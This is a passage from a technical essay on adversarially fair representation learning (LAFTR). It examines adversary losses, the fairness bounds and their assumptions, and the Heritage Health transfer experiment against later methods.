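The example depends on rounding the adversary's outputs at 0.5, but nobody rounds them during training. The gradient reaches the encoder through the unrounded outputs, 0.032 and 0.40, which are very different. The cross-entropy of this adversary is 0.167 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), compared with 0.199 for an adversary that ignores Z and always outputs 0.05. Madras and colleagues print −0.051, the logarithm of 0.95, which can't be right because cross-entropy is never negative. The difference of 0.032 nats between the two adversaries is the mutual information between Z and A, and the encoder can reduce it by making the two outputs more alike.

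Changing the rounding threshold also corrects the adversary's yes/no answers. Rounding up every output above 0.05, the share of people with A = 1, makes the adversary predict A = Z and reach the full 0.368. This works in general because the probability of A = 1 given z exceeds the overall share exactly when z is more common in group 1 than in group 0. The outputs of a perfect cross-entropy adversary are therefore enough to compute Δ*.

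The example also changes the shape of the loss and the weighting of the groups at the same time. Here is what the best adversary does in all four combinations:

| Adversary's loss | Output for Z = 0 | Output for Z = 1 | Discrepancy after rounding at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, average over everyone | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy, groups weighted equally | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.368 |
| Absolute error, average over everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
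| Absolute error, groups weighted equally | 0 | 1 | 0.368 |

Without group weights, absolute error is worse than ordinary cross-entropy because the adversary then gives the same output for both values of Z, so its output carries no information about Z.

The two losses also have the same ideal solution. Song and colleagues point out that both fairness terms are optimal when Z and A are independent.

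But an encoder that also has to predict labels or reconstruct records usually doesn't make its representation fully independent of A, and the weighting then affects which compromise it reaches. Suppose again that 5% of people have A = 1. One encoder leaks a bit that is 1 only for a tenth of the small group, and another leaks a bit that is 1 only for a tenth of the large group. Both bits have a statistical distance of 0.10 and allow the same demographic parity gap. But the first has 0.0152 nats of mutual information with A and the second has 0.0051, so cross-entropy penalizes exposing the small group three times as heavily. The maximum mutual information is also lower when groups are unbalanced. A bit that reveals A completely has only 0.199 nats here, compared with 0.693 for equally large groups, although its statistical distance is 1 in both cases. An owner who uses cross-entropy may therefore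 need a larger γ for unbalanced groups.

So the objection to cross-entropy is weaker than the example suggests, though unequal group sizes still distort its penalty. The distortion should be milder on real data such as Adult, where the groups are much less unbalanced than 95 to 5. Madras and colleagues compared both losses on Adult and found that their own gave better accuracy when the demographic parity gap was small. Elsewhere the results were uneven, which they attributed to unstable training.

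### Balanced error rate

Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, propose a related remedy in a method called CFAIR. They score the adversary by its balanced error rate, the sum of its error rates in the two groups:

BER = P(h = 1 | A = 0) + P(h = 0 | A = 1)

For yes/no answers, LAFTR's demographic parity score is exactly 1 − BER, where BER is the balanced error rate. In the one-bit example, BER is 0.032 + 0.60 = 0.632 for answering A = Z and 1 for always answering 0.

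CFAIR uses two adversaries, one for people with Y = 0 and one for people with Y = 1, because it aims to align the groups within each label. This aim also changes how much accuracy the model has to lose to be fair. The sum of the adversaries' scores, 2 − BER₀ − BER₁, is LAFTR's equalized odds score. In principle, a single adversary that receives Y can replace both, but a small network then has to share its few hidden units between the labels.

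Finding the yes/no classifier with the lowest error is NP-hard for many types of classifier, so nobody knows a fast general method. Zhao and colleagues therefore train with cross-entropy, weighting each person by the inverse of their class's share of the data. Within a label, this is the group-weighted cross-entropy from the table above. The weights matter more for equalized odds than Adult's overall split of 67% men and 33% women suggests, because men are about 85% of the high earners. Within that group, each woman should count more than five times as much as each man.

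Zhao and colleagues also tested a variant of CFAIR that keeps the ordinary loss for predicting income, so it differs from LAFTR mainly in the adversary. On Adult, it reduced the equalized odds gap more than LAFTR did. They credit both the second adversary and the switch from absolute error to cross-entropy, but the experiment changed both at once, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

### Why absolute error is hard to train

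Madras and colleagues acknowledge that absolute error can be difficult to optimize with gradients, and say that other losses may also be suitable. The difficulty comes from the adversary's last step, which converts an unrestricted number s into an output between 0 and 1. Let p be the probability that the adversary assigns to a person's true group. With the usual logistic function, p changes at a rate of p(1 − p) as s changes. Cross-entropy, −log p, has a slope of size 1/p, which cancels the factor p. Absolute error, 1 − p, has a slope of size 1, so the factor p remains.

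| p | Gradient size, cross-entropy: 1 − p | Gradient size, absolute error: p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

When the adversary is confidently wrong, absolute error corrects it a hundred times more weakly than cross-entropy does. This could be a particular problem in adversarial training because the encoder keeps changing. If a number in Z that used to be high for men becomes high for women, the adversary may be wrong about most people and take a long time to recover. Until then, its score is low even though Z still reveals A.

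The best evidence on how absolute error affects training comes from image classification. *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2019) reports results for networks trained on ten classes of images, with 40% of the labels wrong. A network learned 96.2% of the correctly labeled examples when trained with cross-entropy, but only 74.3% with absolute error. The absolute-error network was still slightly more accurate on new images, 66.9% against 63.3%, because it memorized far fewer of the wrong labels. An adversary that guesses between two groups probably learns more easily with absolute error than a ten-class network does. It initially gives the correct answer a probability near 0.5, where the gradient of absolute error is largest, while a ten-class network starts near 0.1.

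Equal weighting also makes estimates from small batches noisy. High-earning women are about 3.7% of the Adult sample, so a random batch of 64 contains two or three of them on average, and about one batch in eleven contains none. An implementation that averages within each batch then has nothing to average for that combination of group and label. Weighting each person by the group's share of the whole dataset avoids the empty average, but the estimates still depend heavily on a few people.

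### What later adversarial methods use

*Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) describes two main strategies, neither of which uses LAFTR's absolute error. One uses the likelihood of the sensitive attribute, as Edwards and Storkey did. The other trains the encoder to maximize the entropy of the adversary's output, which pushes that output toward equal probabilities for every group. With a perfect adversary, average entropy is also highest when Z and A are independent.

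Klein and Nabi's own method, focal entropy, is meant for attributes with many values, such as a person's identity. It puts extra weight on making similar classes hard to tell apart. For the Adult dataset, they treat all values of the attribute as similar, which reduces focal entropy to ordinary entropy, so the method adds nothing for a binary attribute like LAFTR's.

Luo and colleagues keep the test discrepancy as their definition of the best adversary but don't train on it directly. Instead, they use ordinary gradient methods to train a network to predict A, and report that this is good enough in practice. Women make up 33% of their Adult data, and the smaller group is 45% of their Heritage Health data, so results on those two datasets provide little evidence about groups as unequal as those in the one-bit example.

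## What beating the adversary guarantees

Madras and colleagues prove that if even the best possible adversary gets a low score, every classifier that uses only Z has a small demographic parity gap. They prove a similar result for equalized odds. Both proofs are short because an unfair classifier's predictions can be used to guess the group.

### The theorem for demographic parity

Let h* be the adversary with the highest score among all yes/no functions of Z. The theorem is that for every yes/no classifier g that uses only Z,

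Δ_DP(g) ≤ L_Adv(h*)

To prove it, suppose that g makes positive predictions more often for group 0 than for group 1. Turn g into an adversary by reversing its answers, h = 1 − g, so that a positive prediction becomes a guess of group 0. This adversary's score is

E[1 − g | A = 1] − E[1 − g | A = 0] = E[g | A = 0] − E[g | A = 1] = Δ_DP(g)

If g favors group 1, no reversal is needed, and the adversary h = g gets this score. In both cases some adversary scores exactly Δ_DP(g), and h* by definition scores at least as much.

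The lender from the first section approves 44% of group 0 and 20% of group 1. An adversary that guesses "group 1" for everyone the lender refuses is right for 80% of group 1 and wrong for 56% of group 0, so its score is 0.80 − 0.56 = 0.24, which equals the lender's demographic parity gap.

Nobody can improve on this bound without further assumptions, because a hostile user could use h* as the classifier, and its gap would be exactly L_Adv(h*). McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, had already proved the same bound and shown that it is tight. Earlier, *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) described how to convert a discriminatory decision into a predictor of the protected attribute. LAFTR's main theoretical addition is the version for equalized odds.

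*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) states the bound in terms of balanced accuracy, the average of the adversary's accuracy in the two groups. The demographic parity gap is at most twice the best adversary's balanced accuracy, minus 1. If an owner somehow knew that no adversary could exceed 55% balanced accuracy, it could promise a gap of at most 0.10 for every user.

This guarantee bounds the difference between the two groups' rates, which can be small even when their ratio is extreme. Suppose Z contains a bit that is 1 for one man in a hundred and for no women. The statistical distance is only 0.01, but an employer who interviews just the people with a 1 interviews only men. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 80 percent rule uses the ratio of the rates, which is zero here, so this employer would fail it. McNamara and colleagues give a separate bound on the ratio.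 That bound depends on how certain a user can be of someone's group at the most revealing value of Z.

They also derive a bound from the conditional entropy H(A | Z), the uncertainty about A that remains once Z is known. This is the quantity that a cross-entropy adversary estimates:

Δ_DP(g) ≤ 1 − p / max( P(A = 0), P(A = 1) )

Here p is the probability, at most one half, at which a yes/no variable has entropy H(A | Z). When Z and A are independent, the bound is zero if the two groups are the same size and positive otherwise. On Adult, where 67.3% of people are men, the bound can't go below 1 − 0.327/0.673 = 0.51, even if Z contains no information about sex. Weighting the groups equally fixes this, which is another reason to weight them that way when using cross-entropy.

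### The theorem for equalized odds

The second theorem has the same form, Δ_EO(g) ≤ L_Adv(h*), but it uses the equalized odds score, and the adversary receives Y as well as Z. The classifier still receives only Z.

The proof builds an adversary from g separately for each label. Among people with Y = 0, the adversary copies g if g predicts positive more often for group 1, and reverses g if it does so more often for group 0. The first bracket of the score then equals | FPR₀ − FPR₁ |. The same rule among people with Y = 1 makes the second bracket the absolute difference in true positive rates, which equals | FNR₀ − FNR₁ | because each group's true positive and false negative rates add up to 1. The two brackets add up to Δ_EO(g), and h* scores at least that much. For equal opportunity, the proof requires only the Y = 0 case.

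The adversary matched the bad-faith lender's gap of 0.75 by copying the lender's decisions for defaulters and reversing them for good borrowers.

Unlike the first bound, this one can be larger than any gap a user could cause. Suppose Z consists of two bits. Among people with Y = 0, the first bit is the person's group and the second is a coin flip. Among people with Y = 1, the bits swap roles. An adversary given Y can always use the bit that encodes the group and so scores 2, the maximum, whereas no yes/no classifier using only the two bits has an equalized odds gap above 1. The bound is never more than twice the worst gap, though, because a user can always pick the label for which Z reveals more about the group and classify everyone with the rule that best separates the groups within that label.

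Both theorems also apply to classifiers that output a probability, if one treats the output as the chance of a positive prediction and compares expected rates.

### What the theorems assume

The theorems assume that the adversary is the best of all possible functions, the averages are over the whole population, later data come from the same population, the user sees only Z, and A has two values. An owner can check the last assumption, but the others are harder to check.

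An adversary's score is always a lower limit on the statistical distance between the groups' representations, but the owner needs an upper limit. Only the best possible adversary's score serves as both, because it equals the distance. For example, suppose Z is a whole number from 0 to 99, all equally common, and is even for group 0 and odd for group 1. An adversary that can only compare Z with a cutoff has a discrepancy of at most 0.02, but a user who checks whether Z is odd can tell everyone's group.

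A weaker version of the theorem holds for every classifier in a restricted set of functions, provided that h* is the best adversary in the set and the set contains the reverse of each of its functions. In Madras and colleagues' experiments, the networks trained on the frozen encoder have a hidden layer half as wide as Z. On Adult, this layer has 4 units, while the adversary's has 8. The adversary was therefore large enough to reproduce any of these classifiers, although gradient training might not find the best match. Real users have no reason to choose such small networks, and *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warns that users with more powerful models than the training adversary may recover the protected attribute.

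*Deep Fair Learning* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) also derives bounds for particular classes of predictors. Jovanović and colleagues object to such restrictions because the owner can't control which models users choose. They also explain that h* can't be computed for a neural network encoder because the two probability densities it compares are intractable. A small network can be trained instead, but there is no guarantee of how close it comes to h*, and they cite four studies in which adversarial methods overestimated the fairness of their representations.

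McNamara and colleagues similarly criticized the earlier adversarial methods for relying on the failure of "some particular learner" to be unfair. They add that someone who cares only about accuracy may have an incentive to test with a weak learner, because a weak learner makes the representation look fair.

**The whole population.** An owner has only a sample. If no two people in it have the same Z, an unrestricted adversary can memorize everyone's group and score 1, even if Z and A are independent in the population. The resulting bound is useless because it holds for any representation. A small network can't memorize as much, but then the bound covers only users with similarly limited classifiers. The first two premises are therefore hard to satisfy together.

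An adversary's low score on new people can also be misleading if it was trained on too little data. Suppose Z sorts people into a million equally common types, and each type contains members of only one group, so the statistical distance between the groups is 1. An adversary trained on a thousand people can predict the group for only about a thousand types, so its discrepancy on new people is about 0.001. A user with far more data could do much better.

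*Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (Gitiaux and Rangwala, 2020) proves an extreme version of this for injective encoders, which never map two different records to the same Z. For each such encoder, there is a population in which the statistical distance is 1 but every adversary built from a finite sample has a discrepancy of 0. Real populations may be much easier than this worst case, but the owner can't rule it out from the score. Later methods change the encoder or the test so that a bound holds beyond the sample with a stated probability.

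**The same population.** *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023) makes this premise explicit by assuming that tasks may have different labels but share one joint distribution of records and sensitive attributes. The code for marital status from the second section, which gives a 0 to married men and unmarried women, shows what can happen when the population changes. The code reveals nothing about sex in the original table, but suppose a mortgage lender uses it for applicants among whom 90% of the men and 90% of the women are married. Then 90% of the men and 10% of the women have a 0, so the statistical distance is 0.80. Releasing marital status itself would have given a distance of zero among these applicants.

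Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no useful encoder can guarantee demographic parity when the population changes. Any classifier that doesn't give everyone the same answer accepts some members of one group and rejects some members of the other. In a population made up only of these people, the demographic parity gap is 1. Such a population is artificial, but in the mortgage example a change in who applies is enough to break parity.

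One of Lechner and colleagues' illustrations is weaker. They compare a training set of 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other with a bank branch that has 80 and 37 applicants. Their demographic parity gap compares the rate in one group with the rate in the other, so changing the groups' relative sizes doesn't affect it. The gap can change only if the mix of people within at least one group changes.

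The guarantee assumes that the user has only Z. McNamara and colleagues include this in their setting, where the user receives the cleaned data and not the original. But a bank usually knows more about an applicant than a data broker sends it. If it has the marital code and also asks applicants whether they are married, it can work out everyone's sex. For example, a married person with a 0 must be a man. In the original table, the code alone has a statistical distance of 0 and marital status alone has 0.20, but together they have a distance of 1. A small distance for Z therefore doesn't limit what Z adds to information the user already has. The premise that the user has only Z is probably the one that fails most often in practice, because many users know at least a customer's name and address.

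The guarantee assumes two groups. With three or more, an owner could merge some of them to get a binary attribute, but differences may then cancel out. Suppose a classifier accepts half of group 0, everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 2. If groups 1 and 2 are equally large and the owner merges them, the gap between the merged group and group 0 is zero, although the gap between groups 1 and 2 is 1. Similarly, a bound on the gap between patients above and below 70 doesn't cover differences between patients aged 71 and 90. The two-group premise is the easiest to relax, because the owner can bound the distance between every pair of groups, though each pair needs its own comparison.

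### A guarantee for one label only

The demographic parity bound doesn't involve labels, so it applies to every task if its premises hold. The equalized odds bound applies only to the label Y that the adversary received during training. A classifier that predicts another label, Y′, may have a large equalized odds gap even if the adversary's score was zero.

Suppose Y is whether a person would repay a loan, and Z is a single bit equal to Y. Among people with the same Y, everyone has the same Z, so the equalized odds adversary scores 0. As with the lender, 40 of the 100 people in group 0 and 20 of the 100 in group 1 would repay. Another user wants to predict whether people pay their rent on time, Y′:

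| | Group A = 0 | Group A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 1, pays rent on time | 36 | 12 |
| Z = 1, pays late | 4 | 8 |
| Z = 0, pays rent on time | 4 | 28 |
| Z = 0, pays late | 56 | 52 |

Of the 60 people with Z = 1, 48 pay on time, compared with 32 of the 140 people with Z = 0. The most accurate classifier based on Z therefore predicts on-time payment exactly when Z = 1, and it is right for 78% of people. Its false negative rate is 4/40 = 0.10 in group 0 and 28/40 = 0.70 in group 1. Its false positive rate is 4/60 = 0.07 in group 0 and 8/60 = 0.13 in group 1. The equalized odds gap is 0.67, even though this user is merely indifferent and the two groups pay rent on time equally often.

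A weaker guarantee does carry over. Zhao and colleagues prove that if Z is independent of A among people with the same Y, no classifier based on Z, whatever it predicts, has a demographic parity gap larger than the base rate gap of Y. In the example the limit is 0.20, and the rent classifier's gap equals it.

No encoder can extend the equalized odds guarantee to every possible label. For any classifier based on Z that predicts both classes in each group, there is a possible label for which it is right about everyone in group 0 and wrong about everyone in group 1, giving an equalized odds gap of 2. Lechner and colleagues state this result for a fixed population, but their printed proof changes the population.

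The main theorem of Lechner and colleagues concerns two labels, Y and Y′, in the same population. If the base rate of at least one label differs between groups, no representation can allow perfect prediction of both labels and also guarantee equalized odds for both. If a user can predict Y perfectly from the representation Z, then the guarantee for Y′ covers that classifier too, so Y must have equal error rates in both groups as a prediction of Y′. By the same argument, Y′ must have equal error rates as a prediction of Y. Together, these conditions normally force each of the four combinations of Y and Y′ to be as common in one group as in the other, so neither label's base rate can differ between groups. The theorem needs an exception, which Lechner and colleagues don't state, for the case where Y′ is the opposite of Y, because each label then predicts the other with the same error rates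 in both groups, whatever the base rates are.

*Fair Representation* (2021) reaches a compatible result but frames it more optimistically. A representation can satisfy seven group fairness criteria exactly only when the base rates are equal. Otherwise, it offers approximate fairness.

Lechner and colleagues call the search for generally fair representations "basically a futile effort", which is justified if a guarantee has to cover every label or every population. But they accept that demographic parity is achievable in a known, fixed population, and their theorem about two labels rules out only exact fairness combined with perfect accuracy. It doesn't rule out small fairness gaps with reasonable accuracy. Madras and colleagues list when fairness transfers between tasks as an open problem. Their own transfer experiments use the equalized odds adversary, so they test for a property that their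 theorem doesn't guarantee.

### Why the adversary reads the representation

In both proofs, the adversary that matches g's gap needs only g's predictions and, for equalized odds, the label. Showing the training adversary the predictions instead of Z might therefore seem enough.

An adversary that receives only a yes/no prediction has four possible rules: always answer 0, always answer 1, copy the prediction or reverse it. The first two score 0, and the better of copying and reversing scores exactly Δ_DP(g). As Madras and colleagues point out, the adversary's term in the loss is then γ · Δ_DP(g), an ordinary fairness penalty on one classifier that the owner could compute without an adversary. If the adversary also receives Y, the penalty becomes γ · Δ_EO(g).

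Such a penalty doesn't remove information that the classifier ignores. Suppose Z has two entries, a prediction that is equally often positive for men and women, and the person's sex. A classifier that uses only the first entry has no demographic parity gap, so the penalty is zero. The next user can train a classifier on the second entry that has a gap of 1. An adversary with access to Z would have scored 1 during training, which would have penalized the encoder for keeping that entry.

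Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, use an adversary that receives the classifier's unrounded output. This is somewhat stronger than a penalty on the yes/no predictions, because it also covers anyone who applies a different cutoff to the same output. They prove that if an optimal adversary can't predict the protected attribute any better with the output than without it, the output is independent of that attribute. For equalized odds, the independence holds among people with the same label. Their proof that training leads to this point assumes a convex-concave adversary loss, which they acknowledge most neural networks don't have.

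In Zhang and colleagues' artificial example, the guarantee covers only the classifier's prediction. The data consist of a group bit r and a number u that is on average 1 higher in the group with r = 1. Ordinary training gives a prediction based on 0.7u + 0.7r. Training with the adversary changes this to 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. Since u − r has the same distribution in both groups, the new prediction reveals nothing about r. This solves the problem for someone who controls the final classifier, but r and u are still in the data, so anyone who receives them can train another classifier that discriminates.

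Madras and colleagues describe the bound from an adversary that reads Z as "tighter" than the bound from one that reads the classifier's outputs, and elsewhere as potentially greater. "Greater" is the correct word, because the best output-based score already equals the gap for the owner's own classifier, so no bound could be tighter. The best score from reading Z is at least as high, and often higher, because it has to bound the gap for the worst classifier that any user could train. An owner with a single known task may therefore do better with the output-based adversary, which doesn't force the encoder to remove information that the owner's classifier would never use unfairly.

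## Reconstruction and fair predictions on new tasks

A data owner who doesn't know what users will predict needs a representation that supports more than one prediction task. LAFTR's classification and adversary terms don't provide such a representation, so Madras and colleagues add the decoder when they test the encoder on new tasks.

### How a representation can shrink to one bit

Suppose an owner trains an encoder f and a classifier g with β = 0, so that only the classification and adversary terms count. Replacing the representation Z with the prediction g(Z), a single yes or no, would leave the classification error unchanged. It could not raise the best adversary's score, because anything an adversary can infer from g(Z) it can also infer from Z. Every encoder therefore has a one-bit alternative with the same or lower loss, so the objective never rewards keeping more information than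 the prediction.

In *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning*, Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) use the same substitution to criticize their field. Most researchers evaluate a representation mainly on the task they trained it for, and by that standard one bit is as good as a rich vector. One bit is also easier to check for unfairness, since a user can build only four yes/no classifiers on it. But an owner who is content with one bit could simply train a fair classifier and publish its predictions.

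Their figures for Heritage Health show that such a bit would help other users little. They use a somewhat different version of the data, with 218,415 records and age split at 60, and report how often the Charlson label agrees with the labels for four medical conditions. These rates are enough to calculate the best accuracy a user could reach knowing only the true Charlson label.

| Condition code | Agreement with Charlson label | Always giving the commoner answer | Best use of the Charlson label | Full record |
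|---|---|---|---|---|
| METAB3 | 70.3% | 65.1% | 70.3% | 78.4% |
| NEUMENT | 63.3% | 71.4% | 71.4% | 81.4% |
| ARTHSPIN | 61.9% | 67.9% | 67.9% | 79.4% |
| MSC2a3 | 50.0% | 61.9% | 61.9% | 78.4% |

For three of the four conditions, the user predicts no better than by giving every patient the same answer. Training may stop well before the representation is reduced to one bit, and some unrelated information may remain by accident, but an owner can't rely on that.

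A positive β changes the optimum because a decoder can't reconstruct a medical record from one bit. The encoder has to keep details such as lab tests and prescriptions, which are also useful for other medical predictions. With α = 0, training doesn't favor information about the Charlson label over these details. This may be why the setting worked better for transfer, since Z has only 20 numbers on Heritage Health.

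Pouget and colleagues tested reconstruction in three other methods, though not in LAFTR. The clearest result came from FARE, which sorts people into the leaves of a decision tree and gives everyone in a leaf the same representation. When they replaced FARE's label term with a reconstruction term, predictions improved significantly on tasks weakly related to the original label and got worse on closely related ones. In the other two methods, reconstruction brought only minor gains on some tasks, and predictions on MSC2a3 remained poor. FARE did reasonably well on MSC2a3 when trained on that label directly, so the task itself wasn't the problem. The reconstruction version of FARE used up to 12,800 leaves, and FARE's guaranteed bound on unfairness generally couldn't be computed above 200.

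### What the decoder costs

Giving A to the decoder removes the reward for storing A in Z, but not the reward for storing details that are correlated with A. Suppose 40% of older patients and 10% of younger ones take a certain drug. A decoder that receives only the age group minimizes its squared error by outputting 0.4 for older patients and 0.1 for younger ones. The error is 0.24 for older patients and 0.09 for younger ones, or 0.165 on average if the groups are equally large. Recording in Z whether each patient takes the drug reduces this error to zero, but it also gives the demographic parity adversary a score of 0.30. With β = γ = 1, the encoder should leave the drug out, because 0.30 is more than the 0.165 reduction in error.

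Now suppose there are ten such drugs, and patients within each age group take them independently of one another.

| Drugs recorded in Z | Reconstruction error saved | Best adversary's score | Change in total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.165 | 0.30 | +0.14 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.53 | −0.13 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 0.76 | −0.89 |

The reductions in reconstruction error from keeping each column add up, while the adversary's score can never exceed 1. An encoder that can only keep or drop whole columns should therefore keep all ten, even though a user could then guess that patients on at least three of the drugs are old and the rest are young. This rule is right for 83% of older patients and 93% of younger ones.

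If the squared error is averaged over the ten columns instead of summed, recording all the drugs reduces it by only 0.165, and the encoder should drop them. A better encoder could recode the columns to hide more about the protected attribute while losing less other information, but the decoder's reconstruction error always favors keeping every detail, whether or not any user will need it.

### The Heritage Health experiment

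Madras and colleagues trained the encoder on the full training set with α = 0, β = 1 and γ = 1, using the equalized odds adversary, so only the adversary used the Charlson label. They then froze the encoder and split the test set of about 20,000 patients into parts for training, tuning and testing new classifiers. For each of the ten held-back conditions, they trained a network with one hidden layer and no fairness term to predict from Z whether a patient had a claim for that condition.

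They compared LAFTR with four baselines:

- Target-Unfair is a network trained on the raw records for each condition. It should be about as accurate as a user can get.
- Transfer-Unfair is a network trained to predict the Charlson label. Its hidden layer serves as the representation for the new tasks.
- Transfer-Fair is the same, but its training includes a penalty on unfair Charlson predictions.
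- Transfer-Y-Adv uses an adversary like that of Zhang and colleagues, which receives the Charlson prediction and the true label but not Z.

The table gives the equalized odds gaps for six of the conditions and the mean over all ten.

| Condition code | LAFTR | Target-Unfair | Transfer-Unfair | Transfer-Fair | Transfer-Y-Adv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METAB3 | 0.439 | 0.510 | 0.579 | 0.436 | 0.478 |
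| NEUMENT | 0.199 | 0.419 | 0.419 | 0.332 | 0.450 |
| SKNAUT | 0.155 | 0.324 | 0.125 | 0.205 | 0.315 |
| RESPR4 | 0.051 | 0.181 | 0.160 | 0.223 | 0.091 |
| INFEC4 | 0.044 | 0.106 | 0.042 | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| TRAUMA | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.158 | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.232 | 0.249 |

LAFTR had the smallest gap on seven of the ten conditions. On NEUMENT, its gap was less than half that of the network trained on raw records. The smallest gap was slightly below LAFTR's on METAB3 and further below it on SKNAUT and INFEC4. LAFTR was the only transfer method whose gap never exceeded that of the network trained on raw records. The other three each had a larger gap than that network on four conditions, so reusing a representation can make a user's predictions less fair.

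Madras and colleagues report that LAFTR's average relative improvement over Target-Unfair is about 20%. Their figures for the individual conditions average to about 41%, and they don't explain the difference. By the same calculation, the other three transfer methods improved by only 6% or 7%. LAFTR improved much more than the other methods by either figure, but its gap of 0.439 on METAB3 is still very large.

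"Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations" describes LAFTR's loss of accuracy, averaged over the ten conditions, as only marginally worse than that of the other models. It breaks down only fairness by condition, because fairness varied much more than accuracy.

### Why fair Charlson predictions didn't carry over

Although Transfer-Fair was trained to be fair, it was about as unfair on the new tasks as Transfer-Unfair. A penalty on predictions does not remove information that the classifier ignores or that cancels out in the last layer.

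Suppose one hidden unit contains a patient's severity of illness plus their age, and another contains severity minus age, both on suitable scales. The last layer can add the two units to cancel out age, so the Charlson prediction depends only on severity and satisfies the penalty. But the next user receives both units and trains a new last layer to predict another condition. If that condition is more common among older patients, an accurate classifier will subtract the second unit from the first and recover age exactly.

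Transfer-Y-Adv has the same weakness because its adversary receives only the sum, while LAFTR's adversary receives both units. The similar averages for the two output-based methods and Transfer-Unfair fit this explanation well.

### How far the evidence goes

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adversary. Unlike Transfer-Unfair and Transfer-Fair, LAFTR has a decoder and an adversary that takes Z as input, and it trains without a classification loss. There is no baseline encoder trained only for reconstruction (γ = 0), so one can't tell how much of the improvement comes from removing information about age and how much from not training the encoder to predict the Charlson label. A LAFTR encoder with β = 0 would have been just as useful, for measuring the decoder's contribution.

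The ten conditions all come from one set of insurance records. This favors reconstruction, because the columns needed to rebuild a record probably also help predict other medical conditions. The labels aren't near-copies of the Charlson label, though, as Pouget and colleagues' agreement rates show for four of them. LAFTR reduced the gap by 14% on METAB3, the most closely related of the four, and by 53% on NEUMENT, 33% on ARTHSPIN and 22% on MSC2a3. These results don't suggest that LAFTR helps only on tasks close to the training label.

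All the results use γ = 1. Testing a range of values would have shown how much accuracy on new tasks falls as the gap shrinks, and whether an owner could choose γ without seeing those tasks.

The equalized odds theorem doesn't cover these gaps, because the adversary was never given the ten labels. Madras and colleagues report similar results with the other two adversaries, including the demographic parity adversary, which uses no labels. This suggests that the encoder works by removing information about age in general, although a newly trained adversary could still predict age slightly better than chance.

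Small gaps on rare conditions should be interpreted with caution. If a condition affects 9% of patients, a classifier that predicts "no" for everyone is 91% accurate and has an equalized odds gap of zero. Madras and colleagues suspect that some tasks had small gaps because a network could solve them without using age or its proxies. Alternatively, the classifiers may have rarely predicted those conditions, which might explain why all five methods had gaps between 0.019 and 0.032 on TRAUMA. Checking this would require the rate of positive predictions for each condition, since accuracy alone isn't enough.

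The gaps also have no error bars. If the test set was split into three equal parts, about 6,700 patients remained for the final evaluation, and about a quarter of them were in the smaller age group. For a condition that affects 9% of that group, the group's false negative rate is calculated from about 160 people and has a standard error of up to 0.04. The difference between 0.044 and 0.012 on INFEC4 could be noise, but the difference between 0.199 and 0.419 on NEUMENT is much less likely to be.

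The experiment changes the label but not the population. *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2022) studies the opposite case, in which a classifier for one label is used on new people, such as the patients of another hospital. As with the mortgage applicants, a different mix of people can make a fair classifier unfair. If a classifier has a gap of 0 for patients scanned with one machine and 0.40 for those scanned with another, its overall gap can be 0.04 at a hospital that mostly uses the first machine and 0.36 at one that mostly uses the second. The paper's method combines LAFTR with self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions on unlabeled data, and puts extra weight on groups with high error. It needs records and sensitive attributes from the new population, which an owner who sells to strangers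 may not have.

Later comparisons on this dataset are less favorable to LAFTR. Luo and colleagues trained it on Charlson labels, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and found that it exceeded their parity limits more often when users predicted age instead. *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* (2025) reports a significant drop in LAFTR's predictive performance on the Charlson label itself and attributes this to the instability of adversarial training. Neither study repeats the original transfer experiment, so the results don't directly contradict it.

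### One pretrained encoder, many tasks

LAFTR's setting has become more common since 2018, because developers now often train one large encoder and adapt it to many tasks. Much recent fairness work corrects for bias during this adaptation. *FairNVT* (2026) starts from a frozen image encoder and trains two small add-on networks, one for the task and one for the sensitive attribute, then adds noise to the second. *BATED* (2025) splits a language model's output into a fair part and a biased part and trains the fair part on the user's task. Both methods rely on someone who knows the task and wants it to be fair. *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) is closer to LAFTR's aim, since it trains the encoder itself to give every group the same distribution of representations.

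Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, bring an adversary into the pretraining of a tabular foundation model. Such a model learns from a very large number of tables. To make predictions on a new table, it reads some labeled rows as examples and then labels other rows, without any change to its weights. Their model, FairTFM, trained on 300,000 synthetic tables with 150 rows and six features each. For every table, training goes as follows:

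1. Remove one feature at random and treat it as the sensitive attribute, cutting it into categories if it is continuous.
2. Split the rows into examples, which come with labels and sensitive attributes, and queries, which come with neither.
3. Encode all the rows with a shared network. One output network predicts the label of each query row, and an adversary predicts its sensitive attribute.
4. Update the weights, using gradient reversal to make the encoding less useful to the adversary. A weight λ, similar to LAFTR's γ, controls how much this matters.

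FairTFM has no decoder and relies instead on the variety of its training tables. A feature that is sensitive in one table is an ordinary predictor in another, so the network can't lower its loss by always discarding the same kind of information. A single adversary serves all the tables, because training a new one for each would take too much compute. This shared adversary may well be weaker than one that specializes in a single dataset.

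However, FairTFM doesn't fully solve the data owner's problem, because its encoding of a row depends on the labels and sensitive attributes of the example rows. Someone has to encode the data again for each task and specify which attribute to protect, whereas a data owner using LAFTR can release one set of vectors and do no further work.

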